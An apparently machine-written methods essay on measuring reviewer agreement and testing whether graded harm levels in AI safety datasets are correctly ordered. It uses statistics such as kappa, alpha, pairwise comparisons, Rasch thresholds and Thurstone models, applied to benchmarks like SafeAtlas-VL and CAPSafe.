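Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found this pattern in real safety ratings. They tested eight models that accept pictures and text with 726 prompts written to provoke harmful responses. Seventeen reviewers rated the responses of the first four models, and twelve rated the responses of the four successor models. The reviewers gave 82,256 ratings on a five-level scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". The table shows the results for five of the models.

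| Model | Ratings at the lowest level | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 79.3% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89.3% | 64.5% | 0.280 | 0.964 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 70.8% | 0.360 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 61.7% | 0.276 | 0.928 |
| Pixtral 12B | 37.6% | 45.7% | 0.691 | 0.773 |

Agreement measured by AC2 was highest for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and lowest for Pixtral 12B, but alpha was much higher for Pixtral than for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Reviewers disagreed by larger amounts about Pixtral's responses, but those responses covered the whole scale, so the ratings still separated mild cases from serious ones. Disagreements about the Claude models and GPT-5 were mostly between adjacent levels. Across all eight models, reviewers most often confused "not at all harmful" with "mildly harmful".

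Ford and colleagues conclude that agreement was generally strong, especially after allowing for the order of the levels. That is reasonable for their main purpose of comparing the average harmfulness of models. Each Claude Sonnet 3.5 response had about 16 ratings, and an average can be much more reliable than the individual ratings. If alpha is roughly the correlation between two reviewers, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of m ratings as mα/(1 + (m − 1)α). With 16 ratings and an alpha of 0.28, the reliability is 0.86.

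A dataset maker who collects only one rating per response doesn't get that benefit. The low alpha matters more for such a dataset, because single ratings would be a poor guide to which of Claude's responses were harmful.

The uneven use of levels does not fully explain the low alphas. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the lowest rating almost equally often, but their alphas are 0.94 and 0.36. The rest of GPT-4o's ratings were spread fairly evenly over the four higher levels, while more than half of Claude's were "mildly harmful". Reviewers seem to have agreed about which GPT-4o responses were harmful, but much less about which of Claude's were.

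The exact-agreement figures also need caution. Only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's ratings were above the lowest level. Even if each of these were paired with a lowest-level rating, only about 21% of pairs would differ, so average pairwise agreement on the five levels must be at least about 79%. The published figure is 64.5%, so Ford and colleagues must have counted agreement in some other way. They may have treated flat refusals as a separate level, as they did when they analysed which ratings reviewers confused. If alpha also includes that level, some of GPT-4o's high score comes from agreement about what counts as a refusal, because flat refusals make up 63% of its ratings, compared with under 2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

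### Agreement on a selected part of the labels

A team can also get a flattering figure from a sound measure by choosing which items to include. In *Guarding with Judgment*, two reviewers chose one of four actions for each request or response: allow it, allow it with a warning or revision ("warn"), ask for more information first ("review"), or refuse. In the first round, overall kappa and Krippendorff's alpha for unordered labels were both 0.755. The paper reports better results for the two intermediate actions, with 91.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.817.

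That better result covers only the 5,748 cases in which both reviewers chose one of the two intermediate actions. In these cases the reviewers had already agreed on the harder question, which was whether the case called for an intermediate action at all. The result leaves out every case in which one reviewer chose "warn" and the other chose "allow" or "refuse". Of the 4,032 disagreements in the whole set, 3,950 involved an intermediate action, and only 518 of those are in the selected cases.

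At least one reviewer chose an intermediate action in 9,180 cases, and both chose the same one in 5,230, or 57%. This figure understates agreement because it excludes all the cases in which both reviewers correctly avoided the intermediate actions, so it should not be compared with the overall 85.5%. A fairer measure is how often one reviewer chose an action when the other had chosen it. Averaged over both reviewers, the published counts give 93% for "allow", 83% for "refuse", 75% for "review" and 67% for "warn". The 67% is the relevant figure for a user training a filter to give warnings.

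The same counts are a reason not to use a weighted measure here. One reviewer chose "warn" and the other "refuse" in 986 cases, nearly twice as many as the 518 split between "warn" and "review", although "review" comes between "warn" and "refuse" in the paper's list. The need for more information is separate from the degree of risk, so the four actions probably do not form a single scale.

### Stable totals and unstable items

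Two reviewers can produce almost the same totals while disagreeing about many individual items. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people compared pairs of model responses. They sorted the preferred responses from 4,200 conversations in the harmlessness part of the dataset into three categories. They found that 11.8% were acceptable, 44.5% were unhelpful, and 43.7% were harmful but had been preferred because the alternative was worse.

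Each of the 4,200 conversations had only one label, so the team labelled 400 a second time. The number of unhelpful responses went from 184 to 183, harmful ones from 162 to 170, and acceptable ones from 54 to 60. Kappa was 0.50. The second counts add up to 413 instead of 400, so at least one figure must be a misprint, but this has little effect on what follows.

With categories of these sizes, a kappa of 0.50 implies that the two sets of labels matched on about 70% of the responses. Around 120 of the 400 responses changed category, but changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out. Chehbouni and colleagues take the stable totals as a sign that their categorization is reliable. The totals do support the finding that few of the preferred responses were acceptable, since a repeat of the audit would probably give similar percentages, but they do not show that the label on any particular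 response is reliable.

The individual labels mattered too, because the team trained a classifier on them and used it to label the rest of the data. On held-out labels, its accuracy was 81% for harmful responses, 79% for unhelpful ones and 52% for acceptable ones. For some of its apparent mistakes, a second reviewer might have chosen the classifier's label. An auditor who publishes both totals and individual labels should therefore publish the full table comparing the two sets of labels, because changes that cancel out don't appear in the totals.

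### Agreement, correctness and order

Disagreement between reviewers limits their average accuracy. If two reviewers label 30% of the items differently and each item has one right label, at least one of them is wrong on each item they disagree on, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, however. Two reviewers who misread the instructions in the same way, as some did for DICES, could agree on every item and be wrong on some or all of them.

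Agreement also does not show that the levels of a graded scheme are in the right order. In SafeAtlas-VL, a fixed rule turns three judges' verdicts on a request or response into a level. Two people who correctly applied this rule to the same verdicts would get a kappa of 1, even if *boundary uncertain* items were on average less risky than *safe leaning disputed* ones. Weighted measures cannot detect this error either, because they weight each disagreement by how far apart the levels are in the assumed order.

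## Pairwise tests of whether the levels are in order

A graded scheme is in order if, for every pair of levels, an item from the higher level is usually riskier than an item from the lower one. A handful of badly placed items does not refute this claim, and the steps between levels need not be equal. Five levels make ten pairs, four of them adjacent, and the scheme has a fault if even one pair is out of order.

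The simplest test is to show reviewers two items and ask which is riskier. They can answer without knowing what *boundary uncertain* means or where it ends. Wang and colleagues chose this method for SafeAtlas-VL because they thought the boundaries between neighbouring levels were often too subtle for people to assign levels directly.

### How the test works

The auditor first decides how many pairs to draw at each distance between levels. Drawing pairs purely at random would waste much of the reviewers' time. In SafeAtlas-VL, 68% of the pictures are *safe core*, so about 46% of random pairs would contain two *safe core* pictures and would not help test the order.

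Reviewers see the two items without their labels, and the software shuffles their order in case people favour a position. They pick the riskier item or call a tie, and the auditor compares their answers with the labels. Strict accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reviewer picks the higher-labelled item, so a tie counts as wrong. Non-reversal counts ties as right too, so it exceeds strict accuracy by the share of ties.

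Reviewers also need to know what "riskier" means. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) gives an unusually explicit definition, although its reviewers were models. They ranked legal texts by the severity of the harmful content, giving most weight to graphic detail, then to physical violence, sexual content, the vulnerability of the victims and finally the number of victims. Under these rules, a graphic account of one assault could outrank a dry report of a massacre, and different rules could reverse that order. Rankings from separate groups of judge models had a Kendall's tau of about 0.73, meaning they put roughly 87% of pairs in the same order. This suggests that the models applied the definition fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the definition is a good one.

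Wang and colleagues asked their reviewers about "safety risk" and report no further definition. Reviewers may have considered how bad the harm would be, how likely it was, or how clearly the item broke a rule. The levels for requests and responses measure agreement between judges, so some reversals may come from the question rather than the labels.

### The SafeAtlas-VL results

Three reviewers each judged 500 pairs drawn from pictures, requests and responses. In total, 500 pairs were from the same level, 500 from adjacent levels, and 500 from levels two or more apart. The brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals, calculated as if every judgement were independent.

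| Levels of the two items | Higher-labelled item riskier (strict accuracy) | Tie | Lower-labelled item riskier | Non-reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | – | 67.6% (63.4–71.6) | – | – |
| Adjacent | 61.8% (57.5–66.0) | 22.4% | 15.8% | 84.2% (80.7–87.1) |
| Two or more apart | 80.2% (76.5–83.5) | 14.0% | 5.8% | 94.2% (91.8–95.9) |
| All pairs from different levels | 71.0% | 18.2% | 10.8% | 89.2% |

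The labels are clearly related to how risky people judge the items to be. Reviewers called a tie three times as often for two items from the same level as for two from adjacent levels. When they saw a difference between items from adjacent levels, they agreed with the labelled order in 309 of 388 pairs, or 79.6% (interval 75.4% to 83.3%). A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. For levels further apart, again excluding ties, they agreed in 401 of 430 pairs, or 93.3% (90.5% to 95.3%).

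A one-level difference in label is still a weak guide to which item in a particular pair is riskier. In 38% of pairs from adjacent levels, the reviewer did not find the higher-labelled item riskier. Most were ties, but in 79 pairs the reviewer judged the lower-labelled item riskier.

The 67.6% for same-level pairs is not an accuracy score, because two items at the same level can differ in risk, just as two people in the same age group can differ in age. A reviewer who picks one of them has therefore not contradicted the labels. The figure also depends on which levels the pairs came from. Reviewers can easily call two harmless pictures a tie, but disputed requests may be disputed for quite different reasons.

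### What the measures reward

Reviewers who avoid choosing score well on non-reversal. A reviewer who answered "tie" every time would score 100%, and one who picked one of the three answers at random would score 67%. Strict accuracy has the opposite weakness, because an honest tie lowers the score as much as a reversal does.

One remedy is to give half credit for ties, which makes the score equal to strict accuracy plus half the tie rate. The table applies four measures to imaginary reviewers and to the SafeAtlas-VL results. Two of these reviewers can see the difference in half of the pairs and are always right about those. For the other half, one calls every pair a tie and the other guesses.

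| Reviewer or result | Strict accuracy | Non-reversal | Ties left out | Half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "tie" | 0% | 100% | undefined | 50% |
| Picks one of three answers at random | 33% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Sees half the differences, calls the rest ties | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Sees half the differences, guesses the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| SafeAtlas-VL, adjacent levels | 61.8% | 84.2% | 79.6% | 73.0% |
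| SafeAtlas-VL, two or more levels apart | 80.2% | 94.2% | 93.3% | 87.2% |

The two reviewers who see half the differences have equally good judgement, yet strict accuracy and non-reversal rank them in opposite orders. Only half credit gives them the same score. It also gives 50% to anyone who answers without looking, whether by guessing or by calling everything a tie. Leaving ties out shows which way people lean when they see a difference, but a reviewer can reach 100% by picking a side only on the easiest few pairs.

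Wang and colleagues emphasize the overall non-reversal rate of 89.2% as evidence that people follow the intended order. The conclusion is right, but the figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The baseline is high, because reviewers who called the same number of ties and guessed the rest would have scored 59%. The overall rate also depends on the design, which gives equal weight to adjacent and more distant pairs. A larger share of distant pairs would have raised it without any change to the labels.

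### Faults that the pooled figures can hide

The 61.8% combines four boundaries, so one could be much worse than the rest without affecting the total much, just as one category could be much worse than the audit's pooled error rate suggests. Suppose strict accuracy was 73% at three boundaries and 28% at the fourth, and reviewers found the lower-labelled item riskier in about 4% of pairs at each of the three and 50% at the fourth. Average strict accuracy would be 62%, and the overall rates of ties and reversals would also match the published ones. The published figures therefore cannot rule out that two neighbouring levels are in the wrong order.

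The good result for more distant levels does not rule out a swap of two neighbouring levels. If someone accidentally swapped the second and third levels, the first would still be below both and the fourth and fifth above both. Only a comparison of the two swapped levels would reveal the mistake, and only if the auditor reports each boundary separately.

This would probably need no new reviews. If the adjacent pairs were spread evenly, each boundary would have about 125 pairs, enough to notice a reversal as large as the one in the example. A weak boundary would need more. If the true split were 45% in the labelled order, 25% ties and 30% reversed, an auditor would need about 250 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the order was right.

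The 80.2% has a similar problem, because it combines pairs that are two, three and four levels apart. If the rates at these distances were 72%, 86% and 93%, for example, the average would be 80.2% with the same number of pairs from each combination of levels, since three of the six combinations are two levels apart. With the same number of pairs at each distance, it would be 83.7%. Wang and colleagues do not report how many pairs were at each distance.

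They also do not report the results by kind of item. Pictures received their levels through a different procedure than requests and responses did, so the levels could be in order for one group but not the other.

It is also unclear whether the pairs mixed harm categories. A reviewer comparing two gambling requests judges degrees of the same harm, but one comparing a gambling request with a weapons request mostly judges which harm is worse. If weapons requests are more common at higher levels, reviewers could agree with the order because they think weapons are worse than gambling, even if the levels didn't reflect severity within each category. Mixing could also produce ties and reversals between items whose labels are reasonable. A good test would include both kinds of pair and report them separately. The same applies to pairs that compare different types of item, such as a picture with a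 response, if there were any.

Each pair seems to have had only one reviewer. Three reviewers judged 500 pairs each, which matches the study's total of 1,500 pairs. If all three had judged the same pairs, the number of judgements at each distance would be a multiple of three, but it is 500. If so, there is no way to tell how often two reviewers would have agreed about the same pair, and it is hard to distinguish an unusual reviewer from an unusual set of items.

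The intervals in the results table do not allow for differences between reviewers. If the three reviewers had strict accuracies of 75%, 62% and 48% on adjacent levels, the average would be about 62%, but another three reviewers might have a very different average. An interval that allowed for this would extend more than 30 points on either side of the average. If their accuracies were 60%, 62% and 64%, the published result would be much more dependable. Giving all three the same 100 pairs would have shown how much of their disagreement with the labels reflected disagreement among reviewers. In a later study of the filter's risk scores, Wang and colleagues had five reviewers judge each pair.

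### A smaller test with true severity levels

In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) tested whether their severity levels were in order. Their benchmark for household robots covers 41 types of hazard, from leaving a fridge open to covering a lit candle with a cloth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored the severity of every hazard from 1 to 10. The team averaged the two scores and divided the averages at 4, 7 and 8.5 into low, moderate, high and severe levels.

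The two models ranked the hazards almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. The order is therefore reproducible, but both models could make the same mistakes about what is dangerous in a kitchen. So the team drew 30 pairs, five from each of the six combinations of levels, and three people from its own organization independently ranked each pair. The majority ranking matched the labelled order in 28 pairs (93.3%).

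Dividing the pairs equally among the combinations is better than leaving the mix to chance, but 30 pairs is a very small sample, and the Wilson interval runs from 79% to 98%. Even if all five pairs at one boundary were ordered correctly, the true rate there could still be as low as 55%. The test is good evidence that the scale as a whole is not badly out of order, but it provides almost no evidence about any single boundary.

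The comparison with SafeAtlas-VL also favors CAPSafe, because its 93.3% comes from the majority vote of three reviewers, which is wrong less often than a single reviewer. If each reviewer were right on 84% of pairs and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right on 93%. Half of the CAPSafe pairs were adjacent, as were half of the SafeAtlas-VL pairs from different levels. On those SafeAtlas-VL pairs, single reviewers scored 80.1% with half credit for ties and 86.8% with ties left out. The two datasets could easily be about equally well ordered.

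Farag and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 compare every pair of hazards from different levels. The published list has 6 low, 10 moderate, 8 high and 17 severe hazards, which makes 596 pairs, and GPT-5.2 agreed with the labelled order in 84% of them. This is within the interval for the human result, so the two results do not conflict. The 596 pairs provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, because six of the 17 severe hazards are versions of putting metal in a microwave or switching the microwave on with metal inside, so a single opinion about microwaves affects dozens of pairs. A judge model is useful here for finding suspicious boundaries with little effort, so that people can concentrate on checking those.

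### Checking whether the share of unsafe items rises

Another way to test order is to take items already labeled safe or unsafe, sort them into the new levels, and see whether the unsafe share rises from each level to the next. Wang and colleagues did this with validation data from two older datasets, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL. They ran their three judges on the data and calculated the share of items at each level that had been labeled unsafe in the older datasets.

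| Level | Unsafe requests | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe core* | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| *Safe leaning disputed* | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| *Boundary uncertain* | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| *Unsafe leaning disputed* | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| *Unsafe core* | 96.5% | 96.6% |

Unlike the comparison of pairs, these figures cover each boundary separately, and they rise at every step. They can also be used to predict how pairs from adjacent levels would compare. If an auditor drew one request from each of two adjacent levels and kept only the pairs with different older labels, the unsafe request would be at the higher level in about 84% of them. This is an average over the four boundaries, weighted by how often the labels differ. The same calculation gives about 79% for responses. The reviewers' 79.6% for adjacent levels is close to both, which is some evidence that the two tests measure the same thing. The weakest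 boundary by this calculation is between *safe leaning disputed* and *boundary uncertain* responses, at 69%.

The rise in unsafe share across the levels is not fully independent evidence of their order, because Wang and colleagues used the same shares to group the judges' combinations of verdicts into levels. This made the middle levels almost certain to come out in order on these data. A fairer test would group the combinations using half the data and calculate the shares on the other half. The result would probably be similar with a large dataset, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many items each combination had.

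The origin of the older labels is also unclear. In their comparison of datasets, Wang and colleagues list the requests in BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL as all unsafe, and SPA-VL's responses as having preference labels instead of safety labels. But the calibration needs safe and unsafe labels for both requests and responses. To test their own filter, they use a version of SPA-VL's test data from the GuardReasoner-VL team, whose model is one of the three judges. If the calibration labels came from the same source, they might not be independent of that judge.

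The percentages would differ in a dataset with a different share of unsafe items. If the odds that an item is unsafe were twice as high and the judges made mistakes at the same rates, the 21.1% would become 35% and the 55.8% would become 72%. The levels would stay in the same order because the odds would double at every level.

A larger problem is that this test measures how likely an item is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. A crude insult and instructions for a bomb each count as one unsafe item. If the unsafe requests in *boundary uncertain* were all severe and those in *unsafe leaning disputed* were all minor, the unsafe share would still rise from 55.8% in the first level to 84.7% in the second. But if a minor harm counted as 1 and a severe harm as 3, the average harm per request would fall from 1.67 to 0.85. This example is extreme, but the table does not rule out a milder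 version of it.

To test severity, reviewers would have to compare items that are all clearly unsafe and say which would do more harm. CAPSafe comes close, because every item in its comparison is a hazard.

### Criteria from rating-scale analysis

Psychologists and education researchers have long had to check whether the answers on a questionnaire, such as "disagree" and "strongly disagree", work as an ordered scale. Many use Rasch models, which place people and questions on a common line. In the version for rating scales, the probability Pₖ of choosing category k follows:

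log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − Fₖ

B is the person's position on the line, D is the question's position, and Fₖ is the threshold at which category k becomes as likely as the category below it. For a safety label, B − D would stand for how risky an item seems to a reviewer.

Linacre (1997), in *Guidelines for Rating Scales and Andrich Thresholds*, considers a rise in average position from each category to the next essential for accurate measurement. In safety data, the items at each level should therefore have a higher average risk than those at the level below, on a measure that does not depend on the labels. Linacre also asks for at least ten observations in every category, and a pooled sample can have fewer than that at a rare level.

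Andrich (1996), in *Category Ordering and their Utility*, argues that rising averages are not enough to show that categories are in order, and that the thresholds should rise too. In one example, five categories have rising averages of −0.7, −0.5, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, but the thresholds between them are 0.2, −0.9, 0.9 and −0.2. Category 2 is more likely than category 1 only above 0.2, but category 3 is more likely than category 2 above −0.9. Category 2 is therefore not the most likely answer at any point on the line, and neither is category 4. Andrich concludes that people were using three categories.

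Linacre (1999) argues in *Category Disordering vs. Threshold Disordering* that thresholds can be out of order even when the categories are in order. The example is a count of the people in a building that holds about 100, recorded as "fewer than 100", "exactly 100" or "more than 100". The middle category will hardly ever occur, so its thresholds will be out of order, although it obviously belongs in the middle.

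Linacre also used patient records scored on seven levels of functioning. Deliberately swapping levels 1 and 2 put their averages in the wrong order, at −1.97 and −2.18, but the thresholds still rose and so did not reveal the swap. Removing half of the level 2 records instead put the thresholds out of order but hardly changed the averages.

The dispute extends beyond these two. Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, describe considerable controversy over whether disordered thresholds contradict the intended order. *Investigating the Functioning of Rating Scales With Rasch Models* treats thresholds as an empirical test of whether categories reflect increasing levels. Linacre's examples make a good case for using averages to decide whether a safety dataset's levels are in order. Thresholds are better for deciding whether every level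 is wide enough to be worth having. For example, *Boundary uncertain* could be in the right place in the order but cover such a narrow range of risk that another label is always more likely.

Wang and colleagues could check the averages by calculating the average human level for each machine level in the 600 items that reviewers labelled directly. They instead report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.734 between the machine labels and the modal labels. This indicates a strong overall relationship, but kappa changes little when two adjacent levels are swapped. With five equally common levels and otherwise perfect labels, such a swap would lower kappa only from 1 to 0.90.

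### Are comparisons more reliable than direct ratings?

Reviewers use rating scales differently, so one may give a 3 where another gives a 4. Someone who has just read a series of vicious comments may also rate a moderately unpleasant one as harmless. Pairwise comparisons avoid much of this inconsistency, because a strict reviewer and a lenient one can agree about which of two items is worse.

The cleanest evidence that experts agree more when comparing items than when rating them comes from art. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each group of five experts rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared 612 pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.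 These values correspond to average correlations between two experts of about 0.74 and 0.62. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

For each quality, an expert made 612 comparisons but only 50 ratings, so each ranking from comparisons rested on about 12 times as many judgements. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still had the advantage when the number of judgements was equal. Comparisons probably have a similar advantage for safety, where reviewers also differ in strictness, but we can't infer its size from a study of paintings.

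*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which comparisons gave more robust rankings than people's direct ratings, and one with contrasting results. In the paper's own experiments, language models scored political texts for qualities such as fear of immigration. Comparisons worked better than asking for a score from 1 to 9, partly because the models gave the same few scores repeatedly. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers averaged all nine scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Direct scoring had done worse partly because of how the researchers extracted the scores, so a team that uses judge models should try this averaging before paying for thousands of comparisons.

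Labels based on pairwise comparisons can also be wrong. For a public contest, the technology group Jigsaw had people choose the more toxic of two online comments and used the majority answer as the label. In *Which one is more toxic?*, Das, Saha and Das (2022) examined the 100 pairs in which their best single model disagreed most strongly with that label. They judged the human label wrong in 68 pairs and the model wrong in three, and considered the comments equally toxic in the other 29. These figures don't give an error rate for the contest's labels, because the researchers had built the model and selected its largest disagreements. The 29 equal pairs do show why a tie option is useful. Without one, reviewers have to record a preference they may not have, and users of the dataset can't distinguish it from a real one.

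### Where to draw the line between safe and unsafe

Pairwise comparisons cannot show where the boundary between safe and unsafe items lies. If every item in a dataset became more dangerous by the same amount, reviewers would still put every pair in the same order. The items could therefore be perfectly ordered even if all of them were harmless or all of them were unacceptable.

Zhao and colleagues had the equivalent problem with paintings, since they could not determine from comparisons alone which painting deserved a 4. They used the paintings on which experts' ratings agreed closely as fixed points and ordered the others around them using the comparisons. With these fixed points, two different methods of turning comparisons into scores gave nearly identical results. Without them, the average gap between the two methods' scores grew from 0.157 to 0.282 points on the five-point scale.

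For a safety filter, the anchors would be items that reviewers have directly judged acceptable or unacceptable under a stated policy. When Wang and colleagues test filters on their own benchmark, they count *boundary uncertain* and every level above it as unsafe. No result from the 1,500 pairs can justify that choice. The older labels support it only weakly, since 55.8% of the requests and 48.5% of the responses at that level are labeled unsafe.

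By contrast, *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that act as mental health counsellors, tests only the line between harmless and harmful. A model scored the severity of harm in 100 dialogues from 1 to 5, and two experts who had not seen the scores judged whether each dialogue was harmful. When scores of 2 or more were counted as harmful, the model found between 91.5% and 95.2% of the dialogues that the experts considered harmful. Shuffling levels 2 to 5 would not change these results. The paper takes them as evidence that the severity scores capture clinically meaningful distinctions, but they support only the line between 1 and 2. The calculation also left out dialogues on which an expert was neutral, which are probably the hardest to judge.

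A team can test both the order of the levels and the threshold for blocking in one session by asking reviewers which of two items is riskier and then whether each should be blocked. This adds two short questions per pair, and in a study the size of Wang and colleagues' it would yield 3,000 direct verdicts on blocking.

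## Why neighbouring levels are confused

Reviewers of SafeAtlas-VL put pairs from adjacent levels in the labelled order much less often than pairs from levels further apart. The simplest explanation is that adjacent levels differ little in risk, and people's impressions of an item vary by more than that difference. The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a model in 1927. His model explains part of the SafeAtlas-VL results well, and the results it doesn't explain help to identify other causes of the confusion.

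### Thurstone's model of comparison

Thurstone's law of comparative judgement gives every item a position on a scale. A person who looks at an item gets an impression that falls near that position, with some random error. Someone who compares two items is comparing two impressions, and will sometimes get the order wrong, especially if the positions are close.

Let d be the distance between the two items, measured in standard deviations of the noise in a comparison. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of ordering them correctly is Φ(d), the share of that distribution below d. This chance is 50% when d is 0 and 84% when d is 1.

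Ties need one more assumption. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold of perception, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains. With a threshold t, the three possible answers have these probabilities:

right order = Φ(d − t)

reversed order = Φ(−d − t)

tie = Φ(d + t) − Φ(d − t)

*Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) gives the same rule with an extra term for the order of presentation, which matters in chess because white has an advantage. An auditor who shuffles the items can usually omit that term.

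Several other models are closely related to this one. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 uses a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, and Rao and Kupper added their threshold to that version. Davidson's model of 1970 treats ties differently, so that allowing them does not change the ratio of right to reversed answers. Engineers have used the Bradley–Terry model to rank risk scenarios for aircraft wiring.

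*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) illustrates the normal version with 303 students in Vienna who compared six European universities for a semester abroad. On the fitted scale, London lies 0.43 above Paris and the tie threshold is 0.15. The formulas then predict that 61% of students prefer London, 28% prefer Paris and 11% have no preference. The actual figures were 61%, 30% and 9%. The model uses six numbers to describe 15 comparisons, so it could easily have fitted the data poorly.

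### How far apart the SafeAtlas-VL levels are

Wang and colleagues do not fit this model to their pairs. The estimates below are a new calculation from their published percentages.

For adjacent levels, 61.8% of the answers were in the labelled order and 15.8% were reversed. A standard normal distribution has 61.8% of its area below 0.300 and 15.8% below −1.003. So d − t is 0.300 and −d − t is −1.003, which gives a distance d of 0.65 and a threshold t of 0.35. The table adds the same calculation for levels further apart, with 95% margins that treat all the judgements as independent.

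| Levels of the two items | Distance d | Tie threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.65 ± 0.11 | 0.35 ± 0.06 |
| Two or more apart | 1.21 ± 0.13 | 0.36 ± 0.08 |

The model estimates two numbers from two percentages in each row, so it fits each row perfectly whether or not it is true. However, the thresholds are almost the same across rows, although they could have been quite different. Reviewers seem to have needed about the same perceived difference before they would name the riskier item, however far apart the levels were.

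A distance of 0.65 means that the noise in a comparison is about one and a half times as large as the gap between neighbouring levels. That noise comes partly from reviewers' inconsistency and partly from real differences between items at the same level. A bad *safe leaning disputed* request may be riskier than a mild *boundary uncertain* one, and a reviewer who ranks it as riskier is then right. The pairwise results cannot separate the two sources of noise. Showing the same pairs to the same reviewers twice would separate them, because any change in a reviewer's answers would come from inconsistency.

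Distances on a single scale should also add up. If the levels were evenly spaced, items two levels apart would be 1.30 apart on that scale, and items three or four levels apart would be further apart. Strict accuracy for pairs at least two levels apart would then be 83% if they were all two levels apart, and 89% if they were spread evenly over the six possible combinations. Reviewers reached 80.2%. Perhaps nearly all these pairs were two levels apart, or the middle levels are closer together than the outer ones. Some answers may also have been wrong for reasons unrelated to distance, for instance because a reviewer misread an item or cared about a different kind of harm.

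### Too many ties within a level

The model predicts far too few ties between items from the same level. The average distance between such items is zero, so with a threshold of 0.35 or 0.36 the model predicts ties in 28% of pairs, but reviewers called a tie in 67.6%. Matching the reviewers would require a threshold of 0.99, nearly three times as large. Changing the formula does not help, since Rao and Kupper's version predicts ties in 29% to 33% of pairs and Davidson's in 24% to 26%.

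Some same-level pairs probably leave reviewers nothing to compare. Two pictures of gardens are both harmless, and small variations in a reviewer's impression will not make one look dangerous. If such pairs always tied and the model held for the rest, they would have to make up 55% of same-level pairs to account for the observed ties. *Safe core* and *unsafe core* are two of the five levels, so an even draw across levels would take 40% of the pairs from them. Even if all of those pairs tied, the overall tie rate for same-level pairs would reach only 57%. Assuming that they all tie is also generous, because items in *unsafe core* can differ widely in severity.

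The model also assumes that every item produces the same amount of noise. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* describes why this is doubtful in research on perception. When people report whether a signal is present, their internal impressions often vary more if it is there than if it is not. Impressions of disputed items may likewise vary more than impressions of harmless ones. To produce 67.6% ties with an unchanged threshold, the noise in same-level pairs would have to be little more than a third of the noise in the others. That is believable for *safe core* pictures, but much less so for requests on which the judge models disagreed.

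The wording of the question may also have encouraged ties. Wang and colleagues asked whether two items had "the same level of safety risk". A reviewer could take this to mean the same class, and call two plainly forbidden requests equal while thinking that one was worse. But a reviewer who used only two classes, safe and unsafe, would have called many adjacent pairs ties, and only 22.4% of adjacent pairs were ties. The explanation therefore works only if the reviewers' own classes matched the five levels fairly well.

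A later study by the same team suggests that people's tie rate for equal items is not always as high as 67.6%. Five reviewers compared 600 pairs of items. The team's trained filter scored each item's risk from 0 to 100, and the team grouped the pairs by the difference between their two scores. When the scores were less than 5 points apart, 37.5% of the reviewers' answers were ties. This is much closer to the model's 28%, but different reviewers, pairs or instructions could explain the change.

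When scores were 30 to 50 points apart, 90.8% of the answers followed the scores, 2.5% were ties and 6.7% were reversals. A model with a threshold of 0.35 and the same 90.8% would predict about 7% ties and 2% reversals. People who departed from the scores at this distance were therefore usually not undecided, but thought that the item the filter had rated less risky was the riskier one. Either the filter had scored an item badly or they judged risk by a different standard.

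### Why a comparison is easier than a verdict

Signal detection theory explains why reviewers who compare items well can still label them inconsistently. In this theory, d′ is the distance between two kinds of item, measured in standard deviations of the noise in a single impression. A reviewer who must pick the riskier of two items is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). A reviewer who labels each item separately, using the best possible cut-off, is right with probability Φ(d′/2). When d′ is 1, the reviewer is right 76% of the time when comparing items and 69% when labelling them separately.

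Judging one item alone is harder than comparing two items. The best cut-off for a single verdict lies midway between the two kinds of item, so each kind is only half the distance between them from the cut-off. A comparison uses the whole distance, which is twice as large, while combining two noisy impressions makes the noise only √2 (about 1.41) times as large.

The 69% figure also depends on the reviewer using the best cut-off. If a strict reviewer sets it one standard deviation too low, average accuracy on the two kinds of item falls to 62%. Accuracy on comparisons stays at 76% because they do not use a cut-off.

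Barrios and Barrios show the same difference in models, using the MSSBench question about photographing moving trains. Qwen3.5-2B gave the view from above the rail yard an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the view from the track 26.9%. It ranked the two correctly but labelled both safe, because neither probability reached 50%. LFM2.5-VL-3B gave the scenes 1.8% and 70.4%, so it got both the ranking and the labels right.

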